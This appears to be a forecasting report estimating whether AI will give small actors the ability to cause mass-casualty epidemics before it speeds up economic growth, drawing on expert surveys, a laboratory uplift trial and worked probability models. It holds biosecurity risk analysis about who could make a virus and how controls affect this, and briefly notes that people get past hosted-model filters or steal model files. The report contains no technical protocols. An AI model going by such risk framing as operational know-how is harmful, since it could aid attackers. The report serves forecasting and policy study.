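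The experts' forecasts are hard to reconcile. An AI that answers virology questions as well as a strong team would help some attackers. An AI that let half of all untrained people make influenza would enable millions of people to complete that step of an attack, yet the median expert thought it slightly less dangerous. The experts seem to have reacted in much the same way to any alarming news about AI, so we can conclude little from the 1.5% figure except that such news would make them several times more worried.

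OpenAI's o3 model reached the virology standard by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median respondent had expected AI to reach it after 2030, according to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also reached the standard for long written answers about biological threats.

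There is no such evidence for the practical standards. Nobody has published a trial in which beginners try to make influenza. In the nearest equivalent, the Active Site trial, few of the participants with AI completed the core tasks. Zhang and colleagues argue that a lack of expertise used to keep untrained people away from hazardous experiments and that a general-purpose model can now supply that expertise, but their evidence comes only from computer tasks.

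In the study, experts put the risk at 1.5% a year if AI met the virology condition. AI has met it, but that was mostly a surprise to the people who answered, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the study that experts now put the risk at 1.5%.

Forecasters who expected AI to pass the test after 2030 had to imagine AI improving much faster than they believed it was, which probably explains part of the increase. In a later survey, which began after o3 had passed the test, the median was again 0.3%.

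The low figure in the table's last row also depends on conditions that have only partly been met. Developers would have to keep the weights of leading models private and make the models resist jailbreaks, and major economies would have to require DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders. Open-weight models now trail the best closed models by months.

### Predictions about the laboratory trial

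Before the Active Site results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many beginners would complete all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the results.

| | Internet alone | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
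| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The virologists did worst, mainly because they badly misjudged how well beginners would do without AI. They may have forgotten what it was like to learn the techniques. They expected AI to add about ten percentage points, close to the superforecasters' eight, judging by the difference between each group's median forecasts with and without AI. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck.

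The same people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The answers also moved closer together, though respondents had seen one another's forecasts by then and some may have simply moved toward the group's answers.

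A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is a small response to a trial whose result most of the forecasters had predicted wrongly. It is reasonable if they thought beginners were only a small part of the danger, as their other answers suggest. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. AI would then have made beginners five times as likely to succeed, but the median risk estimate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

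Splitting the risk by source may help explain this. Suppose accidents and state programmes account for 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3%, and small actors for the other 0.1. If AI made small actors five times as dangerous and changed nothing else, the total would be 0.2% plus 0.5%, or 0.7%. The split is invented, and respondents may have reasoned quite differently. But the example shows that a forecast of total risk could little more than double even if the risk from small actors rose fivefold.

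GovAI puts the chance of a deliberate attack by a very small group at 0.1% a year without AI help and 0.6% with it, which is close to what this split implies. But Righetti thanks Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute for helping to run a forecasting survey for the GovAI report, so the two sets of numbers are not independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Respondents also predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts look low now because the later RAND and SecureBio reanalysis suggests that newer models would help beginners more. But the forecasts can't be checked until someone repeats the trial.

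### Growth in the United States

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about AI and the American economy. Respondents gave overall forecasts and forecasts for each of three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and it helps run laboratories. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most mental and physical work, and robots can do almost any task in a home or factory.

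Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, giving the slow scenario 45% and the rapid one 13%. The table shows each group's median forecast of average annual growth.

| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
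| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Overall, no group's median comes near mild acceleration even by 2050. In the rapid scenario every group's forecast reaches it, but at very different times. Superforecasters and AI experts pass 3.5% in the late 2020s, while economists expect 3.3% in those years and reach 3.5% only in the late 2040s. Because a 0.4-point difference in expected growth can move the date by twenty years, there is good reason not to rely heavily on any single threshold.

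Medians also don't show how unsure people were. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%, and the median AI expert's from 2.3% to 9.3%. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' overall forecasts for 2025–2029 into one distribution, a tenth of it lay above 4.6%. So the economists as a group put the chance of growth reaching 3.5% or more by 2029, from any cause, at clearly over 10%. The IMF's latest forecasts make growth that fast by 2029 look much less likely.

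Economists who expected AI to improve a lot but growth to hardly change mostly cited slow adoption, along with an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Only two of the 69 respondents came from the survey's pool of well-known economists, and respondents were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting for experience and region made little difference to the results.

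What forecasters disagree about matters for which of the two events comes first. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, including 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Cunningham argued that forecasters mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues found instead that their respondents disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive.

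If Karger and colleagues are right, news that AI is improving quickly should change forecasts of weak ability much more than forecasts of growth. Weak ability depends mostly on how good AI is, but economists who accepted the news would still disagree about growth nearly as much as before. The rapid scenario also requires excellent robots, and AI could become a first-rate scientific adviser without them.

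### Forecasts made later in 2026

The growth survey closed before the strongest models of 2026 appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month, and three rounds between April and July are more recent than the growth survey.

The panel's ratings of AI's likely impact rose modestly over nine months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, respondents rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert still did not expect AI to outperform most professionals at nearly all desk work until 2050, assuming it does so this century.

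In the next round, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance of one by then. Fifty deaths is far below 100,000, and respondents thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were likelier causes than people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

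Nearer the upper scale, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and at 0.08% and 1% if it is slow. These estimates cover every way AI could be responsible, including states using it and AI systems acting on their own, so the chance of a catastrophe caused by small actors must be lower, perhaps much lower.

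For cyberattacks, the same experts forecast only financial losses. They expected the losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to rise from $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. Either would be a large increase in crime, but financial losses are a poor measure of anyone's ability to kill.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, and developing ones by about 6%, if AI progress is rapid. The 5% figure falls between the 3.5% from economists and the 5.3% from AI experts in the earlier survey. But this panel includes both professions and the two surveys cover different regions, so the comparison is not evidence that the events of 2026 changed anyone's mind about growth.

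This round is more useful for judging strong acceleration, because Karger and colleagues asked only about the United States and cut off their combined distributions at 10%. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave one chance in ten that growth in 2050 would reach 10% in advanced economies, and one in ten that it would reach 11% in developing ones, so the chance that world growth reaches 19% that year must be well below one in ten.

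In October, the Financial Times asked 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States about the next decade. 聯合新聞網's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業* reports that 54% expected AI to raise growth and productivity markedly in many or nearly all of the G20 countries. This result sounds more bullish than the earlier surveys, but "markedly" could mean half a percentage point a year, which would leave American growth at about 3%.

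### How the forecasts have turned out

| Question | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI match a top team on the virology test? | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| How long a software task will AI complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by early May |
| Will AI solve, or greatly help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem? | 60% by 2040 | Yes, in November 2026 |
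| How many beginners with AI will complete the core laboratory tasks? | 27% | 5.2% |
| How fast did the US economy grow in the last quarter of 2025? | Over 2% | 0.5% |

Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks done on a computer. The software forecast dates from April and May 2026, and by the time the survey closed, a single model had nearly reached the level that experts expected at the end of the year. Several stronger models have come out since. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave the mathematics forecast of 60% by 2040, which implies about 6% in the first year if the chance was the same every year. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI about a year after that forecast. A 6% event can happen even when the forecast was sound, but together with the other two cases it looks like a pattern.

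Politics has moved quickly too. In the round on harm, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

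Some forecasts have been too fast. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that actual progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast. This suggests that progress has fallen between the survey medians and the boldest predictions, and closer to the boldest predictions.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work, where they expected too much of AI. That evidence comes from a single trial with 2025 models, so it is weaker than the evidence about computer tasks. Still, the natural correction is to expect weak ability earlier than the surveys imply, and to be slower to assume that strong ability follows.

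Growth forecasts are the hardest to score, because the periods they cover have hardly begun. The economists' forecast of 2.5% for 2025–2029 is close to the past year's 2.4%. But even very short-term forecasts can be wrong. Economist Writing Every Day's *What Will the GDP Report Say Tomorrow?* follows four sources, including statistical models, a betting market and a survey of experts. All four forecasts for growth in the last quarter of 2025 were well over 2%, far above the latest estimate of 0.5%. Errors of that size mostly average out over five years, but they are a reason not to read much into forecasters' agreement to within a tenth of a point.

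### The question nobody asked

Forecasts of epidemics are poor guides to how far the ability to cause them has spread. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds. If a million people are able to make an attempt and 0.03 per million of them do so each year, the annual risk is 0.3%. If only 10,000 people are able but 3 per million of them try each year, the risk is also 0.3%. A forecaster who says 0.3% could believe either, although a hundred times as many people are able in the first case. Parry and colleagues also counted accidental releases as human-caused, so a forecaster could say 0.3% while believing that no small actor is able to cause an epidemic.

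Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks which of the two events will come first. The closest is the panel's pair of rounds on harm and growth, in which largely the same people considered both under the same scenarios. But the published medians describe each event separately, and the order also depends on how the two are related. Suppose a panel gives each event a 20% chance by the end of 2035. If the two never happen in the same future, the probability that small actors come first is 20%. If they always happen together, it could be anything from zero to 20%, depending on which tends to come first. The institute could narrow this down by asking each respondent directly which event will come first.

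A prediction market might forecast which will happen first, although Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that markets cover only a small sample of general-interest topics. AI systems might also forecast it, since they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts at the institute think AI systems still trail top superforecasters. Whether the means of mass destruction will spread before growth speeds up is largely a conditional question, because the two events share a cause. Forecasts also can't be checked for years, and the answer may never be clear.

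## A worked estimate under different definitions

The evidence so far is enough for a rough calculation of which event will come first. The calculation starts with a very simple model whose assumptions are wrong, but it is useful to see how they are wrong.

### Two constant rates

Suppose each event has a fixed *hazard rate*, the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call the rate *d* for small actors gaining the destructive ability and *g* for growth speeding up, and suppose that the two events are independent. The chance that neither has happened after *t* years is e^(−(*d*+*g*)*t*). Whenever the first event does happen, the chance that it is the destructive ability is *d*/(*d* + *g*), because the two rates stay in the same proportion throughout. The chance that small actors come first within *H* years is therefore

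*d*/(*d* + *g*) × (1 − e^(−(*d*+*g*)*H*)).

If *d* is 3% a year and *g* is 6%, small actors come first one time in three in the long run. Over ten years, small actors come first in about 20% of cases, growth comes first in 40%, and neither event happens in 41%.

Forecasts of epidemics don't give *d*, which is the rate of gaining an ability. Setting *d* to the experts' 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic and *g* to 6% gives about 5%, but that is the chance that such an epidemic comes before faster growth.

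The rates are not constant either. US growth is measured here as a five-year average, which can hardly pass 3.5% before the end of 2030. Suppose *g* is zero for four years and then 6%, while *d* stays at 3%. In the long run, small actors then come first 41% of the time, compared with 33% if *g* is 6% from the start. Within ten years, the chance of coming first is 24% for small actors and 25% for growth.

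### Why the events are not independent

Both events depend on how fast AI improves, so they tend to happen in the same futures. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. If it is slow, the chance of spread to small actors is 1% a year and the chance of faster economic growth is 2% a year. If it is fast, the chances are 10% and 20%. Over ten years, spread to small actors happens first in 20% of cases, faster growth happens first in 40%, and neither happens in 40%. These results are almost the same as those in the first example.

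The two examples differ once ten years have passed without either event. With constant rates of 3% and 6%, the chance that neither happens in the following ten years is still 41%. In the second example, ten years without either event are strong evidence that progress is slow, and the chance of another ten rises to 70%. Small actors also come first one time in three whether progress is slow or fast, so learning that AI is improving quickly would greatly help a forecaster predict when the first event will happen, but not which one it will be.

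That changes if faster AI raises one rate more than the other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) built a model of this kind for states that secretly develop nuclear weapons. In their model, a state's chance of avoiding detection depends on the gap between the technology that helps it and the technology that helps inspectors. The chance that at least one attempt goes undetected in ten years is 16% with slow AI progress and 33% with very fast progress. If states also try more often once they think they can hide, the 33% rises to 76%.

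Those percentages don't apply to small actors. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to compare policies rather than a forecast, and they acknowledge that real decisions to build a bomb are not independent. But the model shows how one technology can affect both ability and willingness, as Righetti assumes for bioterrorism.

### Dates and delays

The capability dates and delays in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* give a better model than fixed rates. Suppose first that the same AI system is good enough both to speed up growth and to give small actors a strong ability to cause mass destruction. Growth speeds up 4, 6 or 10 years after that system arrives, and small actors gain the ability 3, 7 or 12 years after it arrives, with every combination equally likely.

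| | Growth takes 4 years | Growth takes 6 years | Growth takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small actors take 3 years | Small actors first | Small actors first | Small actors first |
| Small actors take 7 years | Growth first | Growth first | Small actors first |
| Small actors take 12 years | Growth first | Growth first | Growth first |

Small actors come first in four of the nine combinations, or 44%, regardless of when the AI arrives. The arrival date matters only if the forecast has a deadline. If the AI arrives in 2027, by the end of 2035 small actors are first in 44% of combinations, growth is first in 44%, and neither has happened in 11%. If it arrives in 2032, small actors are first in 33% by the same deadline, growth is first in none, and neither has happened in 67%.

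The two events may well need different AI, though, so the estimate depends heavily on which tasks AI learns first. If the AI needed for growth arrives four years after the AI needed for an attack, the spread to small actors comes first in seven of the nine combinations (78%). If it arrives four years before, the spread comes first in only one (11%).

### Estimates for twelve cases

The table below applies this reasoning to the definitions from the start of the report, for destruction on the scale of 100,000 deaths. It gives the chance that each event comes first by the end of 2035. The remaining probability is that neither happens by then. A class of actors counts as having an ability once a tenth of its members have it.

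The ranges are this report's own judgement. They cover the values that seem reasonable on the evidence, and nobody has calibrated them against outcomes.

| Actors and ability | Small actors before mild acceleration | Mild acceleration first | Small actors before strong acceleration | Strong acceleration first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists and expert teams, weak | 90–97% | 1–4% | 93–98% | under 1% |
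| Science graduates, weak | 85–96% | 1–6% | 90–98% | under 1% |
| Anyone, weak | 78–94% | 2–9% | 83–96% | under 1% |
| Specialists and expert teams, strong | 35–60% | 8–22% | 40–70% | under 2% |
| Science graduates, strong | 7–25% | 18–40% | 9–32% | 1–4% |
| Anyone, strong | 2–10% | 20–42% | 3–14% | 1–4% |

Professional risk modellers also rely on judgement at this stage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts to translate test results into risk because the links between them are too complex to calculate directly. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), calls calibration against real outcomes a key unsolved problem and adds that expert groups disagree so much that even their estimates are an uncertain baseline.

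**Growth.** The estimates use about a one in three chance of mild acceleration by the end of 2035. This is a compromise between perhaps 15%, based on the surveys alone, and roughly even odds, based on the likely delay between capable AI and measured growth.

The American economy has grown at this pace before, averaging 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973 according to Karger and colleagues, although the population was growing faster then. Demand is also strong now. Purchases by American households and businesses, excluding changes in inventories, rose at an annual rate of 4.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). The rate reached 5.8% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2021, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). But output grew more slowly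 than these purchases in both quarters, and much of the spending came from richer households whose shares had gained value before the recent fall in AI stocks.

The estimate for strong acceleration is about 2%, because it would require nearly full automation, including robots, within a few years. Even when Karger and colleagues told economists to assume rapid AI progress, the economists' combined forecast gave only a 10% chance of US growth above 8.4% in the late 2040s. Kokotajlo's threshold for world growth, about 9% a year, would give answers between those in the table's two pairs of columns, much closer to the pair for strong acceleration.

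**Weak ability.** The first three rows are similar because a model that anyone can download reaches every class at once. Open-weight models will probably match Mythos 5.2 during 2027, about three years before the growth average could cross the mild threshold. Some specialists already have approved access to models with fewer restrictions. The range for people without training is lower because they may not know what to ask, as most beginners in Reflection AI's planning trial apparently didn't.

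**Strong ability among specialists.** In Righetti's model for GovAI, this row depends mostly on whether any known virus design would work and how unevenly laboratory skill is spread. If a design works and skill is concentrated in a fifth of biology PhDs, each of them has about a 26% chance of starting an epidemic, so specialists have already crossed the one-in-ten threshold. If skill is spread evenly, each PhD has about a 5% chance, and AI that doubled their laboratory success would raise that to just over 10%.

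**Strong ability among everyone else.** In Righetti's scenario, where AI is an effective laboratory coach, only about 1% of people without a science degree could make the virus, a tenth of the share this definition requires. Most people without a science degree would need machines to do the practical work. Over a longer period than the table covers, such machines would probably give small actors this ability before strong acceleration occurs, because strong acceleration also needs capable robots and then another five to fifteen years.

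### The same graduates, two opposite answers

For science graduates and mild acceleration, changing only the meaning of "able" reverses the answer.

On the weak reading, there is perhaps an 88% chance that graduates can get a good enough model by the end of 2030, which leaves little time for growth to cross its threshold first. Through 2035, the central estimate is a 92% chance that small actors gain the means first, a 3% chance that growth crosses its threshold first, and a 5% chance that neither happens.

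The outcome could still be different. Governments might stop developers from releasing the most capable open-weight models, or developers might remove enough dangerous biology from the training data. The plans might also stay as impractical as the reports people wrote with Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's scientific exercise.

On the strong reading, three things have to be true by the end of 2035.

1. A suitable virus design has to exist. To Righetti's 40% for known designs, the estimate adds a two in five chance that scientists or AI will find one if no known design works. Together these give 64%.
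2. AI has to enable at least a tenth of graduates to make the virus within a year. This gets 60%. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasts for the AI group's success in a 2030 repeat of the laboratory trial ran from 8% to 15%. A year allows more practice than the trial did, but a real project is also harder.
3. The remaining obstacles have to leave these graduates with at least a one in ten chance of success. This gets 50%, because Righetti's figures put them almost exactly on the line, at 10.4% if a known design works. GovAI's expert reviewers were more doubtful. Their median estimate was that AI coaching would raise the number of able people of all kinds to 350,000, whereas Righetti's was 981,000.

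Multiplying the three gives about 19%. To estimate which event comes first, suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, graduates have a 30% chance of gaining strong ability by the deadline, and growth has a 50% chance of speeding up. If it is slow, the chances are 8% and 16%. These average to 19% and 33%, the overall figures for the two events.

Both events happen in about 8% of cases. If each is equally likely to come first in those cases, there is a 15% chance that the spread to small actors comes first, a 29% chance that faster growth does, and a 56% chance that neither happens. Faster growth is therefore about twice as likely to come first, whereas on the weak reading the spread to small actors was about thirty times as likely to.

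### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the strong-ability calculation for graduates with one input changed at a time. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Change | Small actors first | Growth first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| AI progress is certain to be fast | 23% | 43% | 35% |
| AI progress is certain to be slow | 7% | 15% | 77% |
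| A known virus design would work | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| No known virus design would work | 9% | 30% | 60% |
| The chance of mild acceleration is 15% instead of 33% | 17% | 13% | 70% |
| Strict controls make the remaining obstacles much harder | 4% | 32% | 64% |

The speed of AI progress greatly affects whether either event happens by 2035, but growth remains about twice as likely to speed up first. The order depends more on doubts about growth. Someone who trusts the economists' surveys over the estimated delays would conclude that the spread to small actors is slightly more likely to come first, even with the same beliefs about biology.

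Whether a working design exists also matters a lot, and more debate may not settle it. GovAI's reviewers split into two camps, so the average of their answers describes few of them. Withholding the evidence that would settle the question is sensible, so outside forecasters may have to remain uncertain.

The assumption about which event comes first when both happen has a smaller effect. If small actors always came first in those cases, their figure would rise from 15% to 19%. If growth always came first, it would fall to 11%.

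The required share of graduates could matter more than any of these. Righetti estimates that 1% of graduates could already make a virus without AI's help. If the definition required only one graduate in a hundred to have strong ability (still 200,000 people), instead of one in ten, the row for graduates would look much more like the row for specialists.

### Controls on access and materials

Graduates are so close to the threshold in Righetti's figures that moderate controls would take them below it. A check on DNA orders that stopped half of all attempts would cut a 10.4% chance of success to about 5%. The chance that graduates stay above the threshold therefore falls from 50% to 15% in the row for strict controls. It stays as high as 15% because AI may be better than Righetti assumed or may learn to defeat the checks. The drop partly reflects where the threshold lies, since two million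 people with a 5% chance each would still be dangerous.

Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey also estimated that, if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, safeguards on AI and checks on DNA orders would together remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

Weak ability is only about plans, so DNA checks would not affect it. The control that matters is on the models themselves. If governments kept every model at least as good as Mythos 5.2 from public release until 2035, the chance that graduates gain weak ability before mild acceleration might fall from about 92% to between 50% and 75%. The chance would stay that high because people find ways past the filters on hosted models and can steal a model's files.

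The timing of controls may matter as much as their strength. In Allison and Herzog's model of nuclear programmes, three large improvements in detection over six years almost eliminate the risk when AI progress is slow. When progress is very fast and states attempt programmes more often as hiding them gets easier, the same improvements cut the ten-year risk only from 76% to 59%. They also found that when the dangerous technology advances quickly, making an improvement two years earlier helps more than doubling its size. Timing probably matters in the same way for controls on small actors, because a model that anyone can download stays available however good later rules are.

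### If mass destruction means the collapse of civilisation

The strong-ability estimates are much lower when the definition requires more destruction. In Righetti's most dangerous scenario, AI also helps attackers find a new virus, and the upper end of the range for deaths in a resulting epidemic is 100 million. The minimum used here for collapse is twelve times as many deaths, or 15% of the world's population. Righetti also notes that forecasters, especially subject experts, consider human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths far less likely than the history of natural epidemics implies.

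At this scale, the chance that specialists gain strong ability by the end of 2035, and before mild acceleration, is perhaps 2% to 8%, compared with 35% to 60% at the scale of 100,000 deaths. The chance that acceleration comes first rises to between 25% and 40%. For graduates, the chance of gaining strong ability first is probably below 2%.

The estimate for weak ability falls less. A model would have to plan something worse than any known disease, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests suggest current models can't do well. But at the present rate of progress, models could improve a lot in nine years, and specialists have perhaps a 35% to 65% chance of getting one that can do this before growth speeds up.
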